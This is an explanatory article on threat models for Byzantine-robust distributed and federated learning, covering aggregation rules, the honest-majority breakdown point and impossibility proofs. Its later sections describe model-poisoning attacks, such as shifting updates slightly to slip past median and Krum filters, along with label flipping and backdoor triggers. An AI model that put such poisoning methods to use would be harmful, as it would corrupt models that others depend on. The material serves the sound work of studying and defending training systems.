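# Worst-case and average-case threat models in robust distributed learning, and the honest-majority assumption

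## What a threat model for distributed learning specifies

Distributed learning trains a single machine-learning model on many machines at once. The machines that do the computing, called workers, each hold or receive a share of the data, and a central server combines their results into one shared model. Engineers distribute training for speed, when a model and its data outgrow one machine, and for privacy, when the data is on phones or in hospitals and its owners will not hand it over. Federated learning is the form in which workers (called clients in this literature) keep their raw data and send only model updates to the server.

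In this arrangement, the server depends on results that it cannot easily check. A worker may crash, compute wrongly because of a defective chip, or belong to somebody who wants to damage the model. A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything at all, whether from a fault or from malice. The name comes from the Byzantine Generals Problem of 1982, in which generals around a city must agree by messenger on whether to attack or retreat, although some of them are traitors (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019, *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*). Any claim that a training method withstands such workers depends on a threat model, which specifies what an attacker can change, what they know, when they act, what they aim to achieve and how many workers they control.

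### One training round

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round of training into five steps. The server selects the workers for the round and sends them the current model. Each worker computes an update from its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which shifts the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the error on a small sample. The server then aggregates the updates into one vector and uses it to update the model.

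In the simplest version, each worker sends a gradient, the vector that shows how the error changes as each parameter changes. The server combines the vectors v₁, …, vₙ from the n workers using an aggregation rule F, and replaces the model's parameters w with w − γ·F(v₁, …, vₙ), where γ is the step size. In ordinary training, F is the mean. Most robust methods change only F and rely on the server being trustworthy.

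An attacker's influence depends on who the workers are. In cross-device learning they are phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues give typical populations of a million to ten billion, from which the server samples 50 to 5,000 per round. A given phone will probably take part in training a model at most once, so one hostile phone among millions may have a negligible effect. In cross-silo learning the workers are organisations such as banks or hospitals, up to about a hundred of them. All take part in every round, so one hostile hospital among ten supplies a tenth of the updates throughout training. A company that trains a model in its own datacentre owns the machines and can shuffle the data among them, and it mostly has to worry about faults.

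### What one update can do to the average

Suppose the model has a single parameter and ten workers report. Nine are honest and send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, which add up to 9. The tenth sends x. The mean is (9 + x)/10, so an attacker can make it equal any target u by sending x = 10u − 9. The table compares the mean with the median and with a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values before averaging.

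| Tenth worker sends | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (honest) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 991 | 100.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| −59 | −5.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The median and the trimmed mean stay between 0.95 and 1.05 whatever the tenth worker sends, but that worker can move the mean to any value. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single worker can likewise control the output of every rule that multiplies the updates by fixed non-zero weights and adds them. A worker that knows the other vectors can subtract their weighted sum from the vector it wants the server to output, divide by its own weight, and send the result.

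A value of 991 among values near 1 is easy to spot, and Yang and colleagues point out that the value an attacker needs grows with the number of workers. Such crude attacks are therefore not the main difficulty. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed in an experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few machines can do significant harm with values moderate enough to escape notice.

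Real models have many parameters, so Yin and colleagues apply the median or the trimmed mean to each coordinate separately. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end, so the server needs an estimate of f, the largest number of Byzantine workers it expects. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it. The server then applies only the update with the lowest score. Norm bounding takes less computation than any of these. The server shrinks every update longer than a set threshold to that threshold, then averages as usual. The median and similar rules can work only while honest workers outnumber Byzantine ones, which is why most of this research assumes an honest majority, f < n/2.

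### The choices in a threat model

The number f is usually a guess. Yang and colleagues call it a "crude upper bound" on the true number of Byzantine nodes. Both the proofs and the settings of the aggregation rules depend on f.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker can access. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the updates themselves, which on a phone means breaking into the device. In data poisoning, the worker runs the prescribed algorithm, but on corrupted data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with the function max(x, y), whose slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No dataset can produce a slope of 50, but a worker that writes its own update can report one. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) further distinguishes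 data poisoning attackers who can corrupt a worker's whole dataset from those who can corrupt only a fraction of it.

Threat models also vary widely in what the attacker knows. At one end, the attacker never sees the model being trained. An attacker whose phone took part in an earlier round knows somewhat more, because they have an out-of-date copy. At the other end, Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, the state of the system and the vectors that the honest workers are about to send. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that attackers know the aggregation rule, but consider access to honest workers' private data impractical.

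Attackers who coordinate can break a rule that withstands a lone attacker. Suppose a server picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to *all* the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The other sends that average, which has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks it. To counter this attack, Krum counts only the distances to each update's nearest neighbours. A threat model may also let workers from different rounds cooperate, or let one person pose as many participants (a Sybil attack).

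A threat model specifies when the attacker acts and whether the set of hostile workers can change. An offline attacker corrupts the data once, before training starts, and the effect may soon fade, while an online attacker adapts from round to round. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, allow up to a fixed number of faulty machines in each round, which need not be the same machines each time. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) covers a "mobile" adversary who picks a new set of workers each round based on what has happened so far. The adversary must pick before seeing that round's gradients, because otherwise the honest gradients might not be statistically independent, as the proof requires. According to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), the vast majority of research fixes the identity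 of the Byzantine workers for the whole of training, although in volunteer computing, for instance, machines fail regularly and unpredictably.

A threat model also specifies the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger and leaves overall accuracy intact. In an example from Avent and colleagues, a backdoored image classifier works normally except that it labels green cars as birds. Backdoor attacks may need fewer hostile workers, and defences built against untargeted attacks often miss them. A small drop in overall accuracy can also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a provider whose model reaches about 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that 85% was attainable.

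### From random faults to coordinated attackers

The mildest common model is the crash fault, in which a worker behaves correctly until it stops and then sends nothing. Hardware can also fail through silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without any error signal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) cites six unplanned interruptions that Meta attributed to such corruption during 54 days of training a large language model. These errors are not deliberate, but they can still do harm. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that they may look like ordinary numerical noise or may make training diverge. In the experiments of *LLM-PRISM* (2026), numerically small errors still led training to a different model, often while the training loss looked normal.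 *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the size of the immediate disturbance is a poor predictor of lasting damage, since some large errors fade while some smaller ones have lasting effects.

Label flipping is the simplest deliberate attack. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, each hostile worker relabels class y as 9 − y, so a 3 becomes a 6, and then trains honestly on the relabelled data. A more careful data poisoner adjusts the amount of mislabelled data so that the resulting update is harmful but still passes the server's filter.

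In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the updates directly instead of corrupting the training data. In the Little Is Enough attack, the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates in each coordinate, then submits the mean plus a small multiple of the standard deviation, which is close enough to the honest updates to pass filtering. Stronger versions choose a harmful direction and search for the largest step along it that the server's aggregation rule will accept. The strongest attackers are Byzantine workers that know everything, coordinate fully and may send any vector.

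This scale ranks failures by intent and information, and its lower levels do not always include the ones below them. A broken chip can output numbers that no dataset would produce, while a label flipper is limited to plausible updates but pushes in a consistent direction. The top level includes all the others, so a guarantee against f Byzantine workers also covers f broken chips or f label flippers. The extra freedom of Byzantine workers does not necessarily let them do more damage. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, for one broad class of problems, the best guarantees against Byzantine workers are optimal even against data poisoning, but *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) reports that Byzantine failures harm performance on unseen data more than data poisoning does.

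### Worst case and average case

Let S be the set of hostile workers and b their strategy, meaning what each of them sends in every round given all that it knows. Let E(S, b) be the expected error of the trained model, where the expectation covers only the chance involved in sampling the honest workers' data. A worst-case threat model requires a bound ε such that

E(S, b) ≤ ε for *every* S of at most f workers and *every* strategy b open to them.

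Blanchard and colleagues' definition of Byzantine resilience has this form for a single round. The f hostile vectors may occupy any positions in the list and depend on the honest vectors in any way. In every case, the server's output must on average point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, and its statistical moments must stay within limits set by those of the honest updates. The accuracy requirement is essential because, as Yin and colleagues remark, a server that always outputs zero is also immune to Byzantine workers but learns nothing.

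An average-case threat model replaces "every" with "typical" or "likely". The term has two meanings in the literature, and what a result can support depends on which one is used.

One is a true probability model, in which the researcher specifies a distribution over S, over b or over both, and bounds the error on average or with high probability. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) does this for the placement of Byzantine workers. Its server divides the workers into random groups, gives every member of a group the same computation, and takes a majority vote within the group. With 300 workers in 100 groups of three, 30 Byzantine workers placed at random hold a majority in 2.7 groups on average. An attacker who knows the grouping and can choose which 30 workers to corrupt puts two in each of 15 groups and controls the vote in all 15. The Byzantine workers may send arbitrary values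 in both cases, so the more than fivefold difference comes only from the assumption about their placement. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) criticizes DETOX for assuming random placement, and designs its own assignment of tasks for an attacker who picks the most damaging set of workers. Participation can also be random, as in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026), where the Byzantine share of a round fluctuates around the share in the whole population.

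The other is a judgement about which attackers are likely. Shejwalkar and colleagues make this judgement without specifying a probability distribution over attackers. They argue from the cost of breaking into phones, from surveys and from discussions with experts that only two kinds of untargeted attacker matter in deployed systems: one that corrupts data in advance without seeing the model, and one that breaks into a very small share of devices and adapts its updates during training. They then look for the most damaging attacks they can build within these two categories. Their method is close to a worst-case analysis over a smaller set of attackers, and its conclusions are only as reliable as the judgement used to choose that set.

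These choices lead to three positions. Researchers who follow Blanchard and colleagues hold that a training method should be guaranteed to withstand anything a minority of workers could do, even with full knowledge and coordination. Shejwalkar and colleagues, and others who start from deployed systems, hold that real attackers are much rarer and weaker, so defences should be judged against that threat and simple defences may be enough. A third group holds that even an honest majority is too generous an assumption, because an attacker may be able to supply most of the participants. This group concludes that the server needs another basis for trust, such as a small dataset that it has checked itself.

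## Why one half is the limit, and when the limit is lower

Suppose a server wants the average of the honest workers' reports, and up to five of its ten workers may be Byzantine. Five workers report 0 and five report 100. The right answer is 0 if the workers reporting 0 are the honest ones, and 100 if the others are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any aggregation rule produces the same output in both. An output of 50 is off by 50 in either case, and any other output is off by more than 50 in one of them.

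An attacker can make the gap as wide as they like. If one group reports a million instead of 100, every output misses one of the two answers by at least 500,000, so no finite error bound covers every attack. A hostile majority can do the same. If six of ten workers are hostile, four of them can pose as a rival group to the four honest workers, and the other two can report anything. One half is therefore the breakdown point of this problem, the smallest share of hostile workers at which nobody can guarantee a bound on the error.

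One more honest worker breaks the symmetry. Suppose eleven workers report, five of them 0 and six of them 100, and at most five are hostile. At least six workers are honest, so the five zeros cannot be the whole honest group. If the honest workers all agree, they must be the six that report 100. If they disagree, they might be, for example, all five zeros and one of the hundreds, with an average of 16.7. The median of the eleven reports is 100, which would then be wrong by 83, but the honest reports are 100 apart. Whenever f is below n/2, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest values, so its error cannot exceed the range of those values.

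### The formal result and its assumptions

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) proved the version that later papers cite, in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*. Each worker has a cost function, such as the model's error on that worker's data, and the server looks for the point that minimises the honest workers' total cost. An algorithm is (f, ε)-resilient if, for every group of n − f honest workers, its output lies within distance ε of the point that minimises that group's total cost. They proved that no deterministic algorithm is (f, ε)-resilient for any ε once f reaches n/2.

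The proof uses two workers, one of them hostile. The hostile worker submits a copy of the honest worker's cost function, shifted sideways by slightly more than 2ε. The server cannot tell which worker is honest, so its output would have to lie within ε of both minima, which is impossible because they are more than 2ε apart. The hostile worker sends only what an honest worker with different data might have sent, so filtering out implausible updates would not help.

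*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) shows that randomness does not get around the proof for guarantees that need to hold only with high probability. A server that tossed a coin between 0 and 100 would be right only half the time. In the paper's argument, half the workers are at −1 and half at +1, and the algorithm must achieve a squared error of at most 1/4 with probability at least 2/3, whichever half is honest. Both error bounds would then hold at once with probability at least 1/3, which is impossible because a single output cannot be within 1/2 of two points that are 2 apart.

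The argument needs several assumptions:

- The server has no trusted data with which to test the two candidate answers.
- It has no way to tell the workers apart, such as a record of their past behaviour.
- It must give one answer. A server that could return a short list would return both 0 and 100, and one of them would be right.
- Nothing known in advance limits how far apart the candidates can be. A server that knew the answer lay between 0 and 100 could return 50 and never be wrong by more than 50.

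Methods that drop one of these assumptions can sometimes work with a hostile majority. For example, the survey by Yang and colleagues describes a method called Zeno that needs only one honest worker, because its server has its own estimate of the true gradient.

The limit also depends on what the server has to achieve. According to Yang and colleagues, a server that must choose among Q hypotheses using its workers' reports can do better than random guessing until the hostile share of workers reaches (Q − 1)/Q, which is nine tenths for ten hypotheses. Beating random guessing is a much weaker requirement than bounding the error under every attack.

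### How the error grows below one half

Staying below one half guarantees only that the error is finite. To measure its size, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced (f, κ)-robustness. An aggregation rule F has this property if, for all vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every group S of n − f workers,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the mean of the vectors in S. The left side is the squared error if S is the honest group. The right side is κ times the variance within that group. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server does not know which workers are honest. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and a smaller κ means a better guarantee. The ordinary mean has no finite κ even when f is 1.

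No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). For example, suppose that n = 100 and f = 25, and that 75 workers report 0 and 25 report 1. The honest workers might be the 75 that report 0. Their variance is zero, so a rule with any finite κ must output exactly 0. But the honest workers might instead be the 25 that report 1 and 50 of those that report 0. Their mean is then 1/3 and their variance is 2/9, so the output of 0 has a squared error of 1/9, which is half the variance. κ is therefore at least 0.5, and the same calculation for general n and f gives f/(n − 2f).

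In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define the smallest κ for which a rule satisfies the inequality, and give upper and lower bounds on it for Krum, the rule that picks the update closest to its neighbours. The table compares these bounds with the floor for all rules and with the guarantee that Allouah and colleagues proved for the trimmed mean, all for 100 workers. The third column gives the square root of the floor, which is the error in units of the honest workers' standard deviation.

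| f | Floor on κ for any rule | Error at the floor, in honest standard deviations | κ of the trimmed mean | κ of Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.35 | at most 0.84 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.71 | at most 4.5 | 1.9 to 8.7 |
| 40 | 2 | 1.41 | at most 36 | 4.5 to 17.5 |
| 49 | 24.5 | 4.95 | at most 3,748.5 | 24.5 to 148.6 |

Quadrupling the number of hostile workers from 10 to 40 raises the floor sixteenfold. With 49 hostile workers, even the best possible rule can be wrong by almost five standard deviations, although the honest workers are still in the majority. An honest majority of 51 to 49 therefore gives much less protection than one of 90 to 10.

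The last two columns bound the worst case, and typical errors may be far smaller. At f = 10, the trimmed mean's guarantee of 0.84 is better than anything Krum can achieve, because Krum returns a single worker's vector and so cannot average out the differences among honest workers. At f = 40, the possible ranges overlap, so the bounds do not show which rule is better. Bareilles and colleagues caution that earlier analyses presented as tight were loose, so the upper figures may exaggerate the true coefficients.

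Allouah and colleagues narrow the gap between existing rules and the floor with a step called nearest neighbour mixing. Before aggregating, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. The coefficients of the trimmed mean and Krum then come within a constant factor of the floor, as long as f is not too close to n/2.

In training, κ multiplies an error that more steps do not remove. Allouah and colleagues consider gradient descent in which every honest worker computes its gradient on all of its data. They measure error by the squared length of the honest workers' average gradient, which is zero at an optimum. After T steps, it is at most 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T, where G² bounds the variance of the honest workers' gradients. If all honest workers had the same data, G would be zero and only the 1/T term would remain, even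 with 49 hostile workers out of 100. Real workers have different data and usually compute gradients from small samples, so hostile workers always have some variation among the honest gradients to exploit.

The ratio f/(n − 2f) also matters for performance on data outside the training set. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* proves that, for one robust rule and f ≥ n/3, Byzantine workers can make the trained model sensitive to a change in a single honest data point, and that this sensitivity grows with the square root of the ratio.

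### Why Krum and Bulyan have lower limits

Some published limits are below one half only because of how a particular rule works. In its original form, Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2. Up to f of the n − f − 2 neighbours that determine an update's score may be hostile. That leaves at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours, and the guarantee needs this number to be at least one. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives an error constant with the same quantity in its denominator, so the constant becomes infinite and the guarantee fails when n falls to 2f + 2.

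For 100 workers, this condition allows 48 hostile workers instead of 49. Allouah and colleagues removed this difference by having the server discard the f most distant vectors, instead of f + 1, when it computes each score. They proved that this version has a finite κ for every f below n/2.

Bulyan has a much lower limit because it filters the updates twice. The server first uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f − 2 updates, then averages the n − 4f − 2 of them closest to their coordinate-wise median. At least one update must pass both filters, so n must be at least 4f + 3. With 100 workers, Bulyan can tolerate at most 24 hostile ones, and at that limit the server averages only two updates.

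According to Bareilles and colleagues, Bulyan came out of work that exposed weaknesses in distance-based rules. An update with millions of coordinates can be close to the others overall but far off in one coordinate, and Bulyan's second filter is meant to catch such values.

Yang and colleagues compared these rules in an experiment with 20 workers training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Four workers were hostile, because five would have exceeded Bulyan's limit. The hostile workers sent random vectors, with tiny values in odd-numbered rounds and values of up to 20 in even-numbered rounds. Bulyan and Zeno lost the least accuracy. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum lost more, although in theory all three tolerate more hostile workers than Bulyan. A rule with a higher limit therefore does not necessarily perform better when there are few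 attackers. However, the researchers tested only one attack, and the hostile workers did not adapt to the rule they faced.

### When honest workers have different data

The limit is lower for every rule if the honest workers' data differ enough. Liu and colleagues found that an (f, ε)-resilient algorithm can exist only if the data are redundant, meaning that for any n − f workers, the best model for any n − 2f of them lies within ε of the best model for all n − f. With ten workers and up to two attackers, any six workers must lead to almost the same model as any eight that include them.

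Without redundancy, hostile workers can pose as honest workers with unusual data. The server then has two groups of n − f workers that look equally plausible but imply different models. When the redundancy condition holds, Liu and colleagues show that an error of 2ε is achievable, but their algorithm examines every possible group and is too slow for practical use.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned the effect of heterogeneity into a formula for the breakdown point. They assume that, for every setting of the model's parameters, the variance of the honest workers' gradients is at most

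G² + B² · ‖average honest gradient‖².

G² is the part of the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero. B describes how fast the disagreement grows with the size of the average gradient, which is typically larger far from the best model. Most earlier analyses set B to zero, which caps the disagreement at G² everywhere.

A fixed cap fails even in least-squares regression, which fits a line to data by minimising squared errors. In an example from the paper, two honest workers have one data point each, and their gradients at parameter value θ are θ and 0. The variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ grows. The average gradient is θ/2, whose square is also θ²/4, so the example satisfies the new condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

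Under this condition, the breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²). It equals one half when B² = 0, one third when B² = 1 and one quarter when B² = 2.

The proof is another version of the symmetry argument. Take 100 workers, of whom up to 25 may be hostile:

- 25 workers have losses that are lowest at some point z.
- 25 workers have losses that are lowest at 0.
- 50 workers have losses that are almost flat, so their gradients are close to zero wherever the model is.

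The best model for the honest workers is close to z if the workers favouring 0 are hostile, and at 0 if the workers favouring z are hostile. The 50 workers in the middle are honest in both cases, but their data hardly favour either answer. Honest workers outnumber hostile ones three to one, but their majority does not help identify the hostile group, because two thirds of the honest workers are in the middle.

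B determines whether the server can rule out such a case as too extreme. When the flat losses are completely flat, the honest group has 25 gradients of size g and 50 that are zero. The mean is g/3 and the variance is 2g²/9, which is twice the square of the mean, so the case is consistent with the assumption when B² is at least 2. For general n and f, the variance is (n − 2f)/f times the square of the mean. This ratio is at most B² when f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). In that range, z can be arbitrarily far from 0 and no bound on the error is possible.

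Heterogeneity also raises the error when the share of hostile workers is below the breakdown point. The smallest error any algorithm can guarantee is proportional to G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With 20 hostile workers out of 100, the fraction in this expression is 1/3 for B = 0 and 1 for B² = 2, so the minimum error triples. Gradient descent can match this error up to a constant factor if the server uses nearest neighbour mixing, but Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that matches it all the way to the breakdown point, so existing methods may fail somewhat before that point.

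The formula concerns the hardest problems that satisfy the assumption, and a given training task may be easier. Allouah and colleagues tested one extreme case on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each worker had images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers joined ten honest ones. The Byzantine workers reversed the direction of their updates (sign flipping). The server combined nearest neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). All four combinations failed to converge once the Byzantine share exceeded one quarter, starting at four Byzantine workers.

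This agrees with a breakdown point well below one half, but it does not confirm the formula precisely. The researchers could estimate B only roughly, and the failure of four rules does not prove that every rule would fail. In the same paper, however, training with the trimmed mean and nearest neighbour mixing succeeded against four different attacks by three Byzantine workers, in a least-squares task where seven honest workers had one distinct data point each. Strong heterogeneity can therefore make training fail, but its effect varies with the task.

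### When there is no server

Every limit so far assumes that each worker reports to a trustworthy server. Without one, workers exchange models directly, and a hostile worker can send different messages to different recipients. This is the Byzantine generals problem, where the limit is one third. According to Yang and colleagues, Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the total.

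The difficulty appears with just three generals, one of whom is a traitor. A loyal general receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the third general says the commander told him to retreat. The loyal general cannot tell which of the two is lying. The one-third limit applies when messages are unsigned, since a signature would show what the commander wrote.

A trusted server avoids the difficulty because it is the only recipient, so attackers cannot send different messages to different recipients. Liu and colleagues note that workers who can all communicate with one another can reproduce the server's work if f is below n/3, using a broadcast protocol that ensures every honest worker receives the same message. For 100 workers, removing the server this way lowers the largest tolerable number of attackers from 49 to 33.

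Many networks are not fully connected. A device in a sensor network, for example, may reach only nearby devices. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, point out that methods in which each worker applies a trimmed mean to its neighbours' models need an honest majority among the neighbours of every honest worker. These methods cannot protect a worker with three hostile neighbours out of five, even if those three are the only attackers in a network of a thousand. He and colleagues therefore measure an attacker's influence by the weight that honest workers give to messages from hostile neighbours, rather than by the hostile share of the whole network.

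They also prove that in some networks a single attacker is enough to defeat every rule. Imagine two groups, A and B, with 50 workers each. Within a group, everyone can communicate with everyone else, but only one link connects the two groups. One hostile worker has a link to each group. All the workers are trying to agree on the average of the numbers they hold, and everyone in A holds 0. Two situations are possible:

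- Everyone in B also holds 0. The hostile worker pretends to be the link to another group like B, whose members all hold 1. The true average is 0.
- Everyone in B holds 1. The hostile worker pretends to be the link to a group whose members all hold 0. The true average is 0.5.

The two situations look the same from inside A because in both, one link leads to a group of zeros and another to a group of ones. Any value A computes is therefore wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. The attacker is one worker out of 101 and controls fewer than 0.1% of the links.

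ClippedGossip, the method He and colleagues propose, limits how far any neighbour can move a worker's model in one round. Its guarantee holds only when the honest workers are well enough connected to one another to outweigh the attackers' influence. The two-group example shows that every algorithm needs some such condition, at least when workers cannot verify who they are linked to.

### What the assumption means

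Researchers who assume that f is below n/2 often justify the assumption by citing the impossibility result. *Tight Stability Bounds* and both papers by Allouah and colleagues do so, with reference to Liu and colleagues. The standard guarantee is unattainable when f is n/2 or more, and even below that limit, achieving it may require more redundancy in the data or more connections in the network. This is a mathematical justification that doesn't depend on how many attackers real systems face, which can only be learned from evidence about those systems.

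## The case for assuming arbitrary and coordinated attackers

Researchers who assume worst-case attackers do so because the server cannot easily check the updates it receives. Blanchard and colleagues considered the classical remedy for unreliable computers, in which several machines do the same work and agree on the result. Making every worker process the same data would remove the benefit of dividing the work. If the workers only voted on which update to apply, they could not tell whether it had been computed correctly from real data. Because the server must therefore use updates it cannot verify, these researchers want a guarantee that covers any updates a hostile minority could send.

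### What such a guarantee covers

A worst-case guarantee extends to attacks that nobody has invented yet. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum shows how. Suppose two of ten workers are hostile. Krum scores each vector by its distances to its six nearest neighbours, ignoring the three farthest vectors, and picks the vector with the lowest score. For any honest worker, at least one of the three ignored vectors is also honest, because only two workers are hostile. The six counted neighbours are no farther away than that one, so the differences among honest workers limit every honest worker's score. If Krum picks a hostile vector, that vector's score is at least as low, and at least five of its six neighbours are honest, so it must be close to them. The proof holds regardless of what the hostile workers sent or why.

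The same guarantee covers accidents. Yin and colleagues note that crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable connections are hard to predict, so researchers usually treat them all as Byzantine failures. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi et al., 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, adds software bugs, network delays and biased local datasets to the list. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) similarly describes Byzantine failure as a worst-case model of crashes, bugs, hacking and corrupted data, equivalent to facing "omniscient adversarial parties". An engineer who adopts this model can use one defence for all of these problems without diagnosing which has occurred.

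Assuming arbitrary attackers also means the engineer doesn't have to guess what an attacker wants, which is useful because researchers disagree about it. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, consider attacks that only ruin a model's accuracy uninteresting, since the attacker gains no lasting benefit and the server will notice. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, suggest that a company might attack a competitor's model this way. A bound on the model's error holds against both saboteurs and broken machines. It gives less protection against a backdoor, which can leave the overall error almost unchanged.

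Worst-case bounds are also easy to reuse. Gaucher and colleagues combine the robustness coefficient κ of an aggregation rule with the heterogeneity bounds G and B from the previous section. They show that, whatever the hostile workers send, the squared error of the server's gradient is at most

κG² + κB² · ‖average honest gradient‖².

Mathematicians have studied optimisation with inexact gradients of this kind for years, and their results now apply to Byzantine workers without further analysis of attacks. For instance, if the honest workers' loss is strongly convex (curved enough everywhere to have a single minimum), gradient descent with a small enough step size settles near that minimum as long as κB² is below 1. With ten hostile workers among 100, a rule that achieved the lowest possible κ, 0.125, would meet this condition for any B² below 8.

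Finally, worst-case analysis can show that a defence leaves little room for improvement. Yin and colleagues proved that, for strongly convex problems, the error of any algorithm is at least proportional to

(α + 1/√n)/√k,

where α is the hostile share, n is the number of workers and k is the number of data points per worker. The 1/√n term remains even if everyone is honest. With 100 workers it equals 0.1, so a hostile share of 10% roughly doubles the minimum error. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Yin and colleagues conclude that the extra error is an unavoidable price of having Byzantine workers, and not a result of choosing a poor defence.

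### Where the number f comes from

All of these guarantees take f as an input. Blanchard and colleagues and Gaucher and colleagues include it in the problem definition, and Yin and colleagues do the same with the hostile share. Damaskinos, El-Mhamdi and colleagues (2019), who built a working system for robust training in *AGGREGATHOR*, also simply assume that an adversary controls a minority of the machines. Fang and colleagues limit their attacker to fewer than half of the workers because manipulating the model would otherwise be easy.

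Chen and colleagues treat f, the number of machines that may be Byzantine, as known to the server because it can estimate f from statistics on past system failures. This is reasonable for random faults. If each of 1,000 machines independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given round, ten will fail on average, and more than 25 will fail in fewer than one round in 10,000. An engineer with good records could set f to 25 and expect that limit to hold.

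Failure statistics do not show how many machines a deliberate attacker could control, because they count only breakdowns that nobody caused on purpose. If 300 of the 1,000 machines run software with the same security flaw, somebody who finds the flaw can take over all 300 at once, and no record of past crashes would predict it. The problem is worse under the threat Chen and colleagues describe. They write that outsiders can easily reprogram the devices in federated learning, and they let the attacker choose a different set of machines in every round. Their model limits how many machines the attacker controls at a time, but failure rates do not justify that limit.

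Records of past attacks would not fill the gap either, since Yang and colleagues point out that the Byzantine model lets an attacker take over nodes undetected. At best, failure statistics give a minimum for f, because f must cover both ordinary faults and attackers. If three machines have crashed and seven are hostile, f must be at least ten.

The worst-case position therefore makes cautious assumptions about what hostile workers do, but it also assumes a limit on how many there are. Whether that limit holds in a real system depends on who can join the training and how hard it is to take over a device.

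### Attacks that defeated earlier defences

The main evidence for assuming worst-case attackers is a series of attacks that defeated defences designed to be robust. In each attack, hostile workers did something that earlier researchers had assumed they would not or could not do.

Before 2019, according to Baruch and colleagues, researchers assumed that attackers had to send values far from the honest ones to do serious damage. In their Little Is Enough attack, all the hostile workers shift their values slightly in the same direction. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are hostile and the server takes a median. The hostile workers need only two honest values above their own to form a majority. Baruch and colleagues estimate that about two honest workers will probably be more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean by chance. If all 24 hostile workers report a value just below those two, it becomes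 the median. They do not need to see the honest updates, because they can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own data.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 workers. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When a fifth of the workers were hostile and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, accuracy dropped by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with the trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. These must be relative drops, since accuracy started below 66%, which would put the final accuracies at about 20%, 29%, 33% and 43%. Random guessing would give 10%.

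Krum did worst because it selects the vector closest to its neighbours, and the hostile workers all send the same vector. A shift of one standard deviation in every coordinate puts that vector about as far from each honest vector as the honest vectors are from one another. But each hostile worker also has several neighbours at distance zero, so it gets a better score than any honest worker. Krum then applies the hostile vector in full. Averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If a fifth of the workers move by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. Averaging is still unsafe, because a single worker can send an enormous value. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who is unsure of the server's rule could assign one worker to do that and use the rest for the small shifts.

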